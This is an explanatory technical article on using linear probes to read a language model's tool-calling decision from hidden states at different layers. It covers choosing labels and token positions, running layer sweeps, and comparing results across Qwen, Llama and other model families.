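# Linear probes for tool intent across transformer layers, and why the best layer differs between model families

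## What a tool call looks like inside a language model

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a large language model use outside software such as a search engine, a calculator or a booking service. A developer describes the available functions in the prompt. The model then either answers in ordinary text or writes a request in an agreed format for the developer's program to carry out. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses numbers inside the model to predict which it will do, and it can make this prediction before the model has written a word. Every layer has such numbers, but some layers give better predictions than others. The best layer can differ between model families, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and the reasons for the difference are unsettled.

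Researchers in this area talk about a model's "decision" to call a tool, but they mean only that the model outputs a tool call rather than ordinary text.

### One multiplication, from prompt to result

Suppose a user types "What is 4,817 × 926?" to a model that has a calculator. The model receives a short text description of the calculator, while the code that does the multiplication stays on the developer's side. Hugging Face's guide *Tool use* shows such a description for a multiplication function. It is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and gives the function's name ("multiply"), a sentence on what it does, and the two numbers it requires, a and b.

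Software then joins this description, any instructions about the model's role and the user's question into one sequence of tokens. A token is the unit a model reads and writes, and can be a word, a piece of a word, or a control token that, for example, marks the start of a turn. Qwen's *Key Concepts* estimates that English text has about three or four characters per token. Qwen3's format puts the tool descriptions first, then an instruction to write any call as JSON between two tags, then the user's message, and finally a marker that opens the model's turn.

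The question is a small part of such a prompt. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the surrounding material at several hundred tokens. The paper also tests longer conversations from a telecom benchmark, with contexts of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools for the model to choose from.

A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the tokens before it. When Qwen3's optional "thinking" mode is off, it starts a calculator call with a special token that opens the tool call, and starts a direct answer with ordinary text, such as "The". Gong and colleagues could therefore measure the model's decision by checking whether the call-opening token scored highest among all candidates for the first token.

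After the opening token, the model writes the name "multiply", the arguments 4817 and 926, and a closing tag. Hugging Face notes that "a model cannot actually call the tool itself," so the developer's program has to find the call in the text, run the function and add the result, 4,460,542, to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes its answer.

Other model families open their tool calls differently, which matters when moving a probe between families. According to Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, calls to the built-in search and Wolfram Alpha tools begin with a special tag, while calls to a developer's own functions in the standard JSON format begin with a curly bracket. vLLM, a program for running language models, has a Llama parser that looks for these two openings and returns everything else as text.

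Gemma 3 has no dedicated token for tool calls. A Google employee confirmed this in the forum thread *Function calling with Gemma 3* and suggested that developers define the output format in the prompt. One of Google's recommended prompts, quoted in Willison's *Function calling with Gemma*, specifies Python-style calls inside square brackets. Gemma 4 does have a special opening token, as the examples in Google's *Function calling with Gemma 4* show. Models tuned from the same base can also use different formats, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, which gives two descendants of Mistral 7B as examples.

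The first output token is a more reliable sign of a tool call in some models than in others. In Qwen3, the token that opens a tool call has no other use. In Llama 3.1, a curly bracket might open a calculator call or a JSON answer that the user asked for, and only the tokens after it distinguish the two.

Parsers also differ in what they count as a call. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making small models call tools more reliably, counted a call whenever a particular tag appeared anywhere in the output. It then checked separately whether the contents were readable as JSON, the tool's name was on the permitted list, and the arguments were present and in the right format. vLLM's Llama parser looks only at how the output begins. If a model wrote "Let me work that out" before a valid call, *ASA*'s rule would count the call but vLLM's parser would miss it. The "call" and "no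 call" labels used to train a probe therefore depend on which rule the parser applies.

### Layers and the hidden state

All of these models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The Llama model that Wang and colleagues tested has 32. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. For one token, the step from one layer to the next is:

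h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ. Many papers call it the residual stream, and *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses both names. After the last layer, the output projection turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary (151,646 tokens in Qwen). Under greedy decoding, the usual setting in these experiments, the model writes the token with the highest score.

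Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at the word "What" cannot contain anything about 926, which comes later. Only the last prompt token can draw on the whole prompt, and its final hidden state produces the scores for the first output token. Most probes for tool calls therefore use the hidden states at that position. In Qwen3's format, the last prompt token belongs to the marker that opens the model's turn. This token is the same whatever the user asks, so any information about the request in its hidden state came through attention.

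Information about whether to call a tool takes some number of layers to reach the last prompt token. Gong and colleagues traced this in Qwen3-8B using pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb. With "write" the model calls a tool, and with "discuss" it replies in text. They copied the hidden state at one position and one layer from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, let the model continue, and checked whether it now called the tool. Copying at the verb worked in earlier layers, while copying at the last prompt token worked in later ones. A probe that reads the last prompt token at too early a layer may therefore miss the relevant information.

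### A linear probe, worked by hand

To build a probe, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand prompts through the model and saves the hidden state h at the last prompt token after one chosen layer. Each state gets a label: 1 if the model went on to call a tool, 0 if it did not. The probe is then a formula that turns a hidden state into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

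The vector w holds one weight for each number in h. The product w·h is the weighted sum of those numbers, b is a constant added to it, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that make the recorded labels most probable. This is logistic regression, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) uses probes fitted this way, with the penalty, to detect faulty calls. The language model's own weights don't change during fitting, and each layer's probe is fitted separately.

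The toy example below shows the arithmetic. Its states and weights are invented, and each state has two numbers instead of thousands. The weights are w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

| Invented hidden state h | Did the model call a tool? | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | yes | 3 | 0.95 |
| (2, 1) | yes | 2 | 0.88 |
| (1, 2) | yes | −1 | 0.27 |
| (2, 2) | no | 1 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | no | −2 | 0.12 |
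| (0, 2) | no | −3 | 0.05 |

If the probe predicts a call whenever p is above 0.5, it catches two of the three calls and raises one false alarm, on the state (2, 2). The false positive rate is the share of no-call cases that the probe flags, here one in three. Move the threshold up to 0.8 and the false alarm disappears without the loss of a correct prediction. The rate therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the probe. (Wang and colleagues use the same term for the behaviour of the language model itself: the share of requests needing no tool on which it calls one anyway.)

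AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC in some papers), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen call above a randomly chosen no-call. The probe correctly orders eight of the nine such pairs in the table, missing only the call at (1, 2) against the no-call at (2, 2), so its AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Because AUROC measures only ordering, a probe with an AUROC of 1.0 will still raise a false alarm on every no-call prompt if someone sets the threshold too low.

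The difference of means gives a second direction for these points and needs no fitting. It is the average hidden state of the calls minus the average of the no-calls. The calls average (2, 1.67) and the no-calls (0.67, 1.67), so the difference is (1.33, 0), which points along the first number alone. The probe's weights also count the second number against a call, which helps it separate (2, 1) from (2, 2). The two directions differ even though they come from the same six states, and in a space of thousands of dimensions they can differ in far more ways.

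Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used the probe to read the decision and the difference of means to steer it. They worked with Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two models that write out their reasoning before they act, on two collections of tool-calling problems. Before the first token of reasoning, the probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three.

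There are practical reasons to look for the decision this early. Wu and colleagues point out that a message sent or a refund issued by mistake is hard to undo. A model that skips a needed tool may also give a wrong answer. Reading the decision takes little compute. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) notes that a probe needs no extra pass through the network, because the model already computes these hidden states while it processes the prompt. The probe does need access to the model's internals, so outside researchers often study models with public weights.

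### How the layer became a question

Layer-by-layer probing began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to the output of each layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image model, the probes' error rate fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Deeper layers make information about the picture easier for a linear classifier to use, but they cannot add any, since each layer works only from the output of the one before it. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) observes that the method has since become a standard tool for language models too.

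There is little reason to expect the last layer to be the best one for probing tool calls, as it was in ResNet-50. The image model was trained on the same labels that the probes predicted, and its last layer feeds a linear classifier for those labels. A language model's last layer feeds the scores for the next token, where the choice between calling a tool and not calling one matters only through the token that opens a call. The argument about information also changes when a probe reads a single token. Attention keeps adding material from the rest of the prompt, so the hidden state there can become more informative with depth, and later layers can then overwrite what the probe was using. It would not be surprising if probe accuracy peaked in a middle layer.

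In February 2026, Wang and colleagues described a method that adds a direction to the hidden state at one layer. To choose the layer, they ran a layer sweep, fitting a probe at each layer and keeping the layer with the best AUROC on prompts set aside for that choice. The probe separated requests that need a tool from requests that do not, which is close to predicting whether the model will call a tool but not the same. They chose layer 18 for a small Qwen2.5 model and layer 23 of 32 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They attributed the difference to "architectural/training differences" and advised rerunning the selection for each model, because reusing Qwen's layer "blindly can be suboptimal".

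The advice is sensible, but the explanation is a guess, because the paper has no experiment that separates the effect of architecture from that of training. The two models also differ in size.

We also can't compare the layer numbers 18 and 23 directly, because models have different numbers of layers. Researchers usually compare relative depth instead, which is a layer's number divided by the model's total number of layers. Layer 16 is at 0.5 in a 32-layer model and 0.33 in a 48-layer one, and Llama's layer 23 is at about 0.72. Even at the same relative depth, two models may be at different stages of processing.

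The "best layer" may also be less well defined than the term suggests. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that probes could read the upcoming call from most layers and token positions in nearly every model it tested. It used a modest threshold, a Matthews correlation of 0.4 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect), so there may be real differences between layers above it. But if accuracy is nearly flat across the top layers of the curve, changing a few test prompts can move the best layer by several layers, and a gap of that size between Qwen and Llama would not need to be explained by architecture or training.

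## Choosing what the probe predicts and where in the prompt it reads

A layer sweep finds the best layer for one label at one token position, and papers on "tool intent" use at least six different labels. If a probe for Qwen predicts whether a request needs a tool, and a probe for Llama predicts whether the model will call one, the best layers may differ because of the labels rather than the models.

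| Label | Positive case | What a researcher has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated necessity | A person or another model judges that the request needs a tool | Nothing on the model under study |
| Measured necessity | The model gets the answer wrong without the tool | One or more answers without the tool |
| Call made | The model's output contains a call | One answer with the tool available |
| Call-token log-probability | The token that opens a call scores high as the first output token | One pass over the prompt |
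| Tool choice | The call names one particular tool | One finished call |
| Faulty call | The call has, for example, a wrong argument | One finished call and a checker |

The possible labels for a probe can disagree about a single request. An annotator would probably say that 4,817 × 926 needs a calculator. A model that always gets the product right on its own doesn't need one, but it may call the calculator anyway, and may then enter the wrong number.

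### How far the label alone moves the best layer

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) fitted probes for three labels to the same prompts, always reading the last prompt token. The labels annotate the request: whether it depends on outside information, such as a footballer's current club; whether it takes processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison; and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. Language models wrote many of the 1,600 training requests and reviewed the labels. The researchers chose each probe's layer by its accuracy on 160 validation requests.

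| Model (number of layers) | Outside information | Processing | Change to the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 14 | 7 | 16 |
| Qwen 3 8B (36) | 36 | 20 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42) | 23 | 10 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B (32) | 20 | 8 | 22 |

In Qwen, changing the label moves the best layer by as much as 16 layers. The exact numbers are not very reliable, though, because each of the 160 requests counts for 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, the best layer never leads the next-best by more than two requests, and it usually ties with another layer. In Gemma, layer 23 has the highest accuracy, alone or tied, for all three labels. The processing probe ended up at layer 10 only because of a tie-break.

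The order in which the labels become readable has better support. In Qwen, the processing probe passed 97% accuracy at layer 9, while the probe for outside information stayed below 95% until layer 21. This may be because numbers and words like "total" indicate a request for arithmetic, whereas whether a fact could be out of date depends on what the fact is. The experiment involved no tool calls, so it shows only that features of a request relevant to tool use can become readable at different depths.

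### Measuring need on the model itself

An annotated label is the same for every model, although a large model may solve a multiplication that a small one gets wrong. Cheng, Fan and colleagues therefore measured the need for a tool separately for each model in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They used 4,000 generated arithmetic problems, from "21 + 59" to long chains of operations, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual reliability. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B each answered every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in the choice of tokens (a sampling temperature of 0.7). A question counted as tool-necessary for a model unless all ten of its answers were right.

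By this rule, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14.4% of the arithmetic problems and Llama 3.2 3B needed one for 52.1%, so using the same annotated label for both models would have been wrong for one of them on many problems.

The rule is strict enough that a question the model answers correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being labeled "necessary" after ten runs. A rerun could change the label, and no probe can predict that random variation. When Cheng and colleagues varied their settings, going from five runs to fifteen raised the average share of tool-necessary arithmetic problems from 26.2% to 34.7%. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 had a smaller effect, increasing the share from 29.9% to 33.3%.

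They then gave the models a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for TruthfulQA, and recorded whether each model made a call under greedy decoding. These are the arithmetic results:

| Model | Needed, called | Needed, not called | Not needed, called | Not needed, not called | Mismatch | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 438 | 140 | 1,526 | 1,896 | 41.7% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 253 | 581 | 481 | 2,685 | 26.5% | 0.16 |
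| Llama 3.1 8B | 419 | 1,204 | 335 | 2,042 | 38.5% | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 526 | 1,559 | 600 | 1,315 | 54.0% | −0.07 |

The mismatch is the share of problems on which the model either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it needed. On arithmetic, it ranged from 26.5% for Qwen3-4B to 54.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. On TruthfulQA, all four models fell between 30.8% and 41.8%. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator when it didn't need to, while the other three models mostly failed to call it when they needed it. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-8B instead searched too little.

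The last column follows from the four counts. It is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure that Cheng and colleagues used for their probes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" predictions, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. If each call in the table counts as the model's prediction that it needs the tool, Qwen3-8B has TP = 438, TN = 1,896, FP = 1,526 and FN = 140. The numerator is 830,448 − 213,640 = 616,808. The denominator is √(1,964 × 578 × 3,422 × 2,036), or about 2,812,000, so the MCC is 0.22.

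Accuracy would be a poor measure with such unbalanced classes. A constant prediction that Qwen3-8B never needs the calculator would be right on 86% of the problems without distinguishing between them. The MCC doesn't reward this, because a constant prediction makes its numerator and denominator both zero, so it is undefined (many programs report it as 0). The MCC can also be negative, as it is for Llama 3.2 3B, which called the calculator on 31% of the problems it could do alone and on only 25% of those it couldn't.

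### Probes for need and for action

Cheng and colleagues fitted one probe for measured necessity and another for the call made, at every layer and each of the last 20 tokens of the query. They tested both on the held-out 30% of questions. As a rule of thumb, they call an MCC of 0.3 to 0.5 moderate to good, and anything higher good to strong.

On arithmetic, the necessity probe passed 0.4 across broad regions of the middle and late layers in most of the models, well above the 0.22 that the best model scored with its own calls. On TruthfulQA it passed 0.4 in far fewer places, mainly close to the last token in the middle and late layers of the Llama models. The paper's explanation is that a long sum looks hard, whereas the wording of a factual question gives little clue to whether the model knows the answer. If this is right, the arithmetic probe may partly be measuring the length of the sum,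 so it needs the kind of control test described in the next section.

The call was easier to predict than necessity. Its probe worked at most layers and tokens and did best in late layers near the end of the prompt. The same comparison on Llama 3.1 70B covered its 80 layers and the last five tokens. On arithmetic, the call probe had an MCC of at least 0.4 at 98.75% of these layer-token positions, and the necessity probe did at 86.25%. On TruthfulQA, the shares were 90.25% and 39.50%.

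Cheng and colleagues also noticed that the two Qwen models shared one pattern of layers and tokens where the necessity probe scored well, and the two Llama models shared another. This is an early hint that a model's family affects where a signal is readable, but it rests on comparing maps of the scores by eye for two models per family.

They then tested whether the two probes use the same direction by computing the cosine similarity of their weight vectors, w₁·w₂ / (|w₁||w₂|), which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the Qwen models on arithmetic, the cosine was fairly high in parts of the middle layers. It fell to near zero in the late layers at the last token, where it was also low for the other models and for TruthfulQA. In the 70B model's final layer, it was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

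In the paper's interpretation, this explains the mismatch because information about need is present, but at the point that produces the first output token it lies along a different direction from the decision to call. The fall from the middle layers to the late ones supports this explanation, but the near-zero values are weaker evidence than they seem. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so noisy estimates of two related directions can also appear nearly perpendicular.

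Nor do weight vectors at right angles have to give different predictions. Suppose that two of the numbers in the hidden state are always equal. A probe that puts all its weight on one of them and a probe that puts all its weight on the other have a cosine of 0, yet they score every prompt identically. A better test would correlate the two probes' scores across prompts:

correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

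Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which describes how their components vary together. The table of mismatches is perhaps the more convincing evidence that need and action are separate, because it doesn't depend on any probe's weights. If two labels have a correlation of 0.22 or less, their probes can't both be accurate and still agree with each other.

To locate the source of the errors, Cheng and colleagues compared the necessity probe at the last layer and last token with what the model did. In Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, most mismatches were cases where the probe was right about the need and the model acted otherwise. Many of these were cases where the probe was confident. The authors call this a "knowing-doing gap". "Knowing" may be too strong a word, since a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network never uses. The hidden state could record how hard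 a sum looks without this having any bearing on calculators. The authors themselves say that the necessity result remains correlational. (They also used the probe to force or block calls, which reduced the mismatch.)

Asking the model whether it needs a tool is no substitute for a probe. When Cheng and colleagues asked models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a tool was necessary, the answers correlated only weakly with measured need on arithmetic (MCC 0.07 to 0.23). Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question. Asking also altered the behaviour they wanted to measure, changing whether Qwen3-8B made a call on 49% of the arithmetic problems. Choo and colleagues also found that asking the model was less accurate than probing on their annotated labels. Given four worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 68% of requests, compared with 94% for the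 probes.

### Need is not the same as benefit

A model can need help that the tool fails to provide. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish need from utility, running each request once without the tool and once with a compulsory call. The model needs help if its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level. Utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, and it can be negative.

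In one of the paper's tests, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described 500 people, places and other entities, and its answers were scored for factual accuracy. Web search improved 44% of the answers on the 350 entities where the model needed help, but worsened 32% of those on the 150 where it already did well.

The paper's latent estimators are small neural networks trained to predict need and utility from the hidden state of the final token in the last layer. They are not linear probes, but they take the same kind of input. For most of the models, the need estimator was more accurate than the model's own statement about whether it needed help. The utility estimator was unreliable, which is unsurprising because a call helps only if the tool's output is good and the model makes good use of it, and the hidden state before a call can contain little information about either.

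Predicting need was enough to improve some decisions. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched by default on the entity task, and using the need estimator to decide when to search raised its score from 0.70 to 0.79. But on a set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, the same method lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43, even though the calculator makes no mistakes. Wu, Lee and colleagues did not try different layers to find the best one, and describe their results as a lower bound on what hidden states could offer.

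*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* avoids choosing a layer in a different way, by joining the last prompt token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and fitting a single probe to it. The probe predicts whether a task is tool-necessary, meaning that the model failed when forced to answer without tools. On 2,250 test tasks, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B, with two Llama models in between. The tasks came in three difficulty levels, so a probe might score well just by telling easy tasks from hard ones. Within the medium level, where the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, the AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.91.

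This may be the simplest option for someone who only wants to read the signal. However, the probe has tens of thousands of inputs or more and only 900 training examples, so the fit relies heavily on the penalty that keeps the weights small. It also doesn't show where to intervene.

### The call, the tool and the mistake

The call itself is the easiest label to collect, but a plain yes or no can be inconvenient. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, found that Qwen3-4B called a tool on only 7% of their test questions. A probe trained on those labels would have few positive cases. They used a graded label instead, the log-probability of the token that opens a call:

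s(q) = log p(opening token | prompt with question q)

Computing this label takes one pass over the prompt, and the model doesn't have to write anything. The label measures how close the model came to calling a tool, even when it didn't call one. Chen and colleagues ranked a few thousand questions by it and compared the top group with the bottom group. The label misses calls that begin partway through an answer, so they used real outputs whenever they needed actual call rates. It also requires a token that only tool calls use, so it doesn't work for Llama 3.1, which starts its calls with a curly bracket.

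These two labels should stay readable in the last layers because of how the model scores tokens. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's score is the product of its output weights and the final hidden state, and the model opens a call when the call token outscores all the others. If the model's ordinary answers mostly begin with a handful of words, subtracting those words' output weights from the call token's already gives a fairly good linear probe. No similar mechanism guarantees that need is readable in those layers. On the same model, a sweep for the call label may favour later layers than a sweep for need, simply because the final hidden state has to determine whether the first output token opens a call.

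Tool choice raises a different problem because the model writes the tool's name after the opening token, so at the last prompt token it is still at least one step from naming the tool. Wu and colleagues treat tool choice as a separate label. Chen and colleagues have evidence that it is separate from the decision to call. When they raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 7% to 82%, 99% of its calls on arithmetic problems still went to the calculator.

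A probe for faulty calls has to read even later. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses the hidden state at the last token of the finished call. The paper tests 18 models on 750 problems each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calling. An automatic checker sorted the results into correct calls and six kinds of error. Ordinary software can catch some of these errors, such as output it can't parse or a tool that doesn't exist. A probe would be most useful for errors that software can't easily catch, such as a plausible but wrong value like 962 in place of 926.

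Most models had an AUROC above 0.80 across most layers, with the best results in the middle to late layers. The 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than those with around 8 billion. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the study saved only every fifth layer. It also left out models with an accuracy of 80% or less, including Llama 3.1 8B. Each remaining model made fewer than 150 errors, with at most about 45 of them in the test set.

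### Before, during and after the reasoning

The last prompt token is the natural place to read if the model answers immediately. A reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it acts, and a probe could read any of them. Esakkiraja and colleagues compared nine positions, from the last prompt token to the first token after the reasoning.

They used two sets of problems. When2Call, from NVIDIA, has requests for which the right response is to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information, or say that the available tools can't help. The other set combines simple BFCL requests with requests that don't match any available tool. They had Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B reason about and respond to each request, then labelled it by whether the model had called a tool, ignoring the benchmark's own answer. They then fitted a separate probe for each position at every fourth layer and scored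 each probe with five-fold cross-validation.

The strongest probes were in the middle to late layers. The AUROC was above 0.90 at the last prompt token, dropped sharply about 5% to 10% of the way through the reasoning, and then rose to nearly 1.0 by the end.

The dip is odd because the model can still attend to the last prompt token, where the information remains. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty, perhaps as a way of checking the decision. The dip could also come from variation between tokens. The last prompt token is the same in every prompt, and the token that ends the reasoning is more or less the same. The token 5% of the way through the reasoning could be any word, and much of its hidden state will represent that word and the next one, so a probe there has to find the same signal among much more variation. The experiment can't separate these explanations.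 Averaging the hidden states over a stretch of reasoning tokens might, since it would remove much of the variation between words but not real uncertainty.

The probe at the last prompt token agreed with the probe at the end of the reasoning in more than 80% of cases. The authors conclude that the models often settle on an action before any visible deliberation. Their steering experiments changed some actions, which supports the idea that the early signal affects what the model does. In the remaining cases, up to a fifth of the total, the reasoning may have changed the outcome or the early probe may have been wrong, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many are of each kind. Early agreement was lower in GPT-OSS-20B, which they tested as a supplement, than in the two main models.

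Models seem to settle on a call's arguments later than on the tool. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on making agents faster, tested this without a probe by forcing Qwen3-32B to begin a tool call immediately after its first output token and comparing the result with the call it made after reasoning freely. The tool's name matched in 74.6% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark, while the arguments matched exactly in 7.6% to 83.9%. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, the share of exact argument matches rose from 7.6% at the start to 61.0% after four fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. Because the test forces a call, it can't show whether the model would have made one.

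### Matching the label and the position to the job

To avoid needless calls, the probe should predict measured necessity at the last prompt token, before the model generates any of the call. A probe that predicts whether the model will call the tool would be useless here, since a perfect one would reproduce every needless call. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses the necessity probe's output to choose a sentence that starts the model's response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Across the models in the study, this cut tool calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by 1.7%. The developer still has to test whether the tool helps when the model does need it, because neither the label nor the probe covers that.

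Monitoring may need two probes. The first predicts the call a model will make and reads the last prompt token, which gives the earliest warning that the model is about to send a message or issue a refund. With a reasoning model, a second reading at the end of the reasoning is more reliable but comes later. The second probe detects faulty calls and reads the last token of the finished call, which is still early enough to stop the developer's program from running it.

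For steering, the label should be the call made or its log-probability, because steering is meant to change those. In the late layers, a direction fitted to the need for a tool may differ from one fitted to the call, if Cheng and colleagues are right about the angle between the two. The log-probability also lets a researcher try many layers and steering strengths without generating any text, which is how Chen and colleagues searched for theirs.

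Researchers usually collect the hidden states for a steering vector at the last prompt token. This position suits later layers better than early ones, because in early layers the deciding information is still at the verb, as Gong and colleagues found with "write" and "discuss".

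## Fitting a probe at every layer and testing what it has learned

Once a researcher has chosen a label and a token position, a layer sweep is quick to run. Saving the hidden states takes most of the time, and each probe then takes seconds to fit on an ordinary processor. The steps are:

1. Put every request into the model's own chat template, with the system prompt and tool descriptions that the finished application will use.
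2. Run each prompt through the model once and save the hidden state at the chosen token after every layer.
3. Set aside a test set, and split the other prompts into training and validation sets. Keep near-copies of a prompt in the same set.
4. Standardise the hidden states at each layer, using statistics from the training set only.
5. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, separately at each layer.
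6. Score each layer's probe on the validation set, and repeat with several random splits into training and validation prompts.
7. Plot the average score against relative depth with error bars, choose a layer, and use the test set once, for that layer.

### How the steps affect the curve

The template affects the labels as well as the hidden states. With Wang and colleagues' system prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B called a tool on 11% of the requests that needed one. Without a system prompt it never called one, so a probe for calls would have had no positive cases. Stray characters also change the hidden states. Wu and colleagues' prompts contain a doubled curly bracket because of how their software fills in the template, and nobody can reproduce their exact hidden states without it.

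Software built for fast generation may not give access to every layer. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* generated answers with vLLM, then ran each prompt and its finished answer together through a slower Hugging Face version of the model in one pass. This gives the same hidden states as during generation, apart from rounding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Saving the hidden states for only one token per prompt keeps the files small. For Qwen3-4B, that is 37 vectors of 2,560 numbers per prompt, or about 170 megabytes for 900 prompts at two bytes per number.

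Qwen3-4B has 36 layers but gives 37 vectors per token, because the token's vector before the first layer is included. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* counts that vector as layer 0, so the last layer is 36. Wu and colleagues number the first real layer 0, so their last layer is 35. Copying a layer number from one codebase to another can easily introduce an off-by-one error. Hugging Face's library usually applies the model's final normalisation to the last vector it returns, so the last point on a layer-by-layer curve may not be comparable with the others.

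Standardisation removes what all the hidden states have in common. In Gemma 3 4B's layer 20, Wu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between requests for the same tool and 0.996 between requests for different tools. After they subtracted the average over all requests, the same-tool similarity was 0.54, and comparing each request with the average state for each tool picked the right one of 15 tools 97% of the time. The usual formula also divides by the spread of each component:

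x = (h − μ) / s

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each component over the training prompts. Dividing by s matters because the penalty discourages large weights, and a component with small values needs a large weight to have any influence. Hidden states usually get larger from layer to layer, so without the division the same penalty would constrain the probe less in later layers and could favour them in the comparison. Dividing each of the probe's weights by the same s gives its direction in the original hidden state.

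The fit minimises this sum:

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)|w|²

The first part is large when the probe gives the recorded labels y a low probability. The second is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. scikit-learn, the usual software, uses C = 1/λ instead, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Training accuracy is useless for comparing layers here because, with 900 prompts and 2,560 components, some linear classifier will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

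The strength of the penalty, λ, can matter as much as the choice of layer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests values of λ between 1 and 100,000, using probes on all layers joined together. The AUROC ranged from 0.863 to 0.894 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.935 to 0.949 for Qwen3-4B. Choosing λ on validation data at each layer is therefore safer than fixing one value for all of them. The number of prompts matters less than one might expect. The six models' AUROCs were between 0.81 and 0.89 with 90 training tasks, and between 0.89 and 0.96 with 900.

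Near-copies are common because researchers often generate prompts from templates. If "What is 4,817 × 926?" is in the training set and "What is 4,871 × 962?" is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognising the template. In the same paper, the training and test tasks come from the same 15 task generators. As a check, the researchers trained on three of the five generators in each category and tested on all five. The results hardly changed, but three fifths of the test tasks still came from generators used in training.

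A harder check used six collections of real search questions. On these, the original Qwen3-4B probe had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.80, compared with 0.948 on its own benchmark. Most of that drop seems to come from the questions themselves rather than the change of dataset, because new probes trained on the search questions did only a little better, at 0.64 to 0.84.

Finally, the error bars. A standard formula gives the approximate standard error (SE) of an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ positive and n₀ negative cases:

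SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 35 wrong calls and 190 correct ones, about the size of the test sets in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.047. Two neighbouring layers could differ by several hundredths through chance alone.

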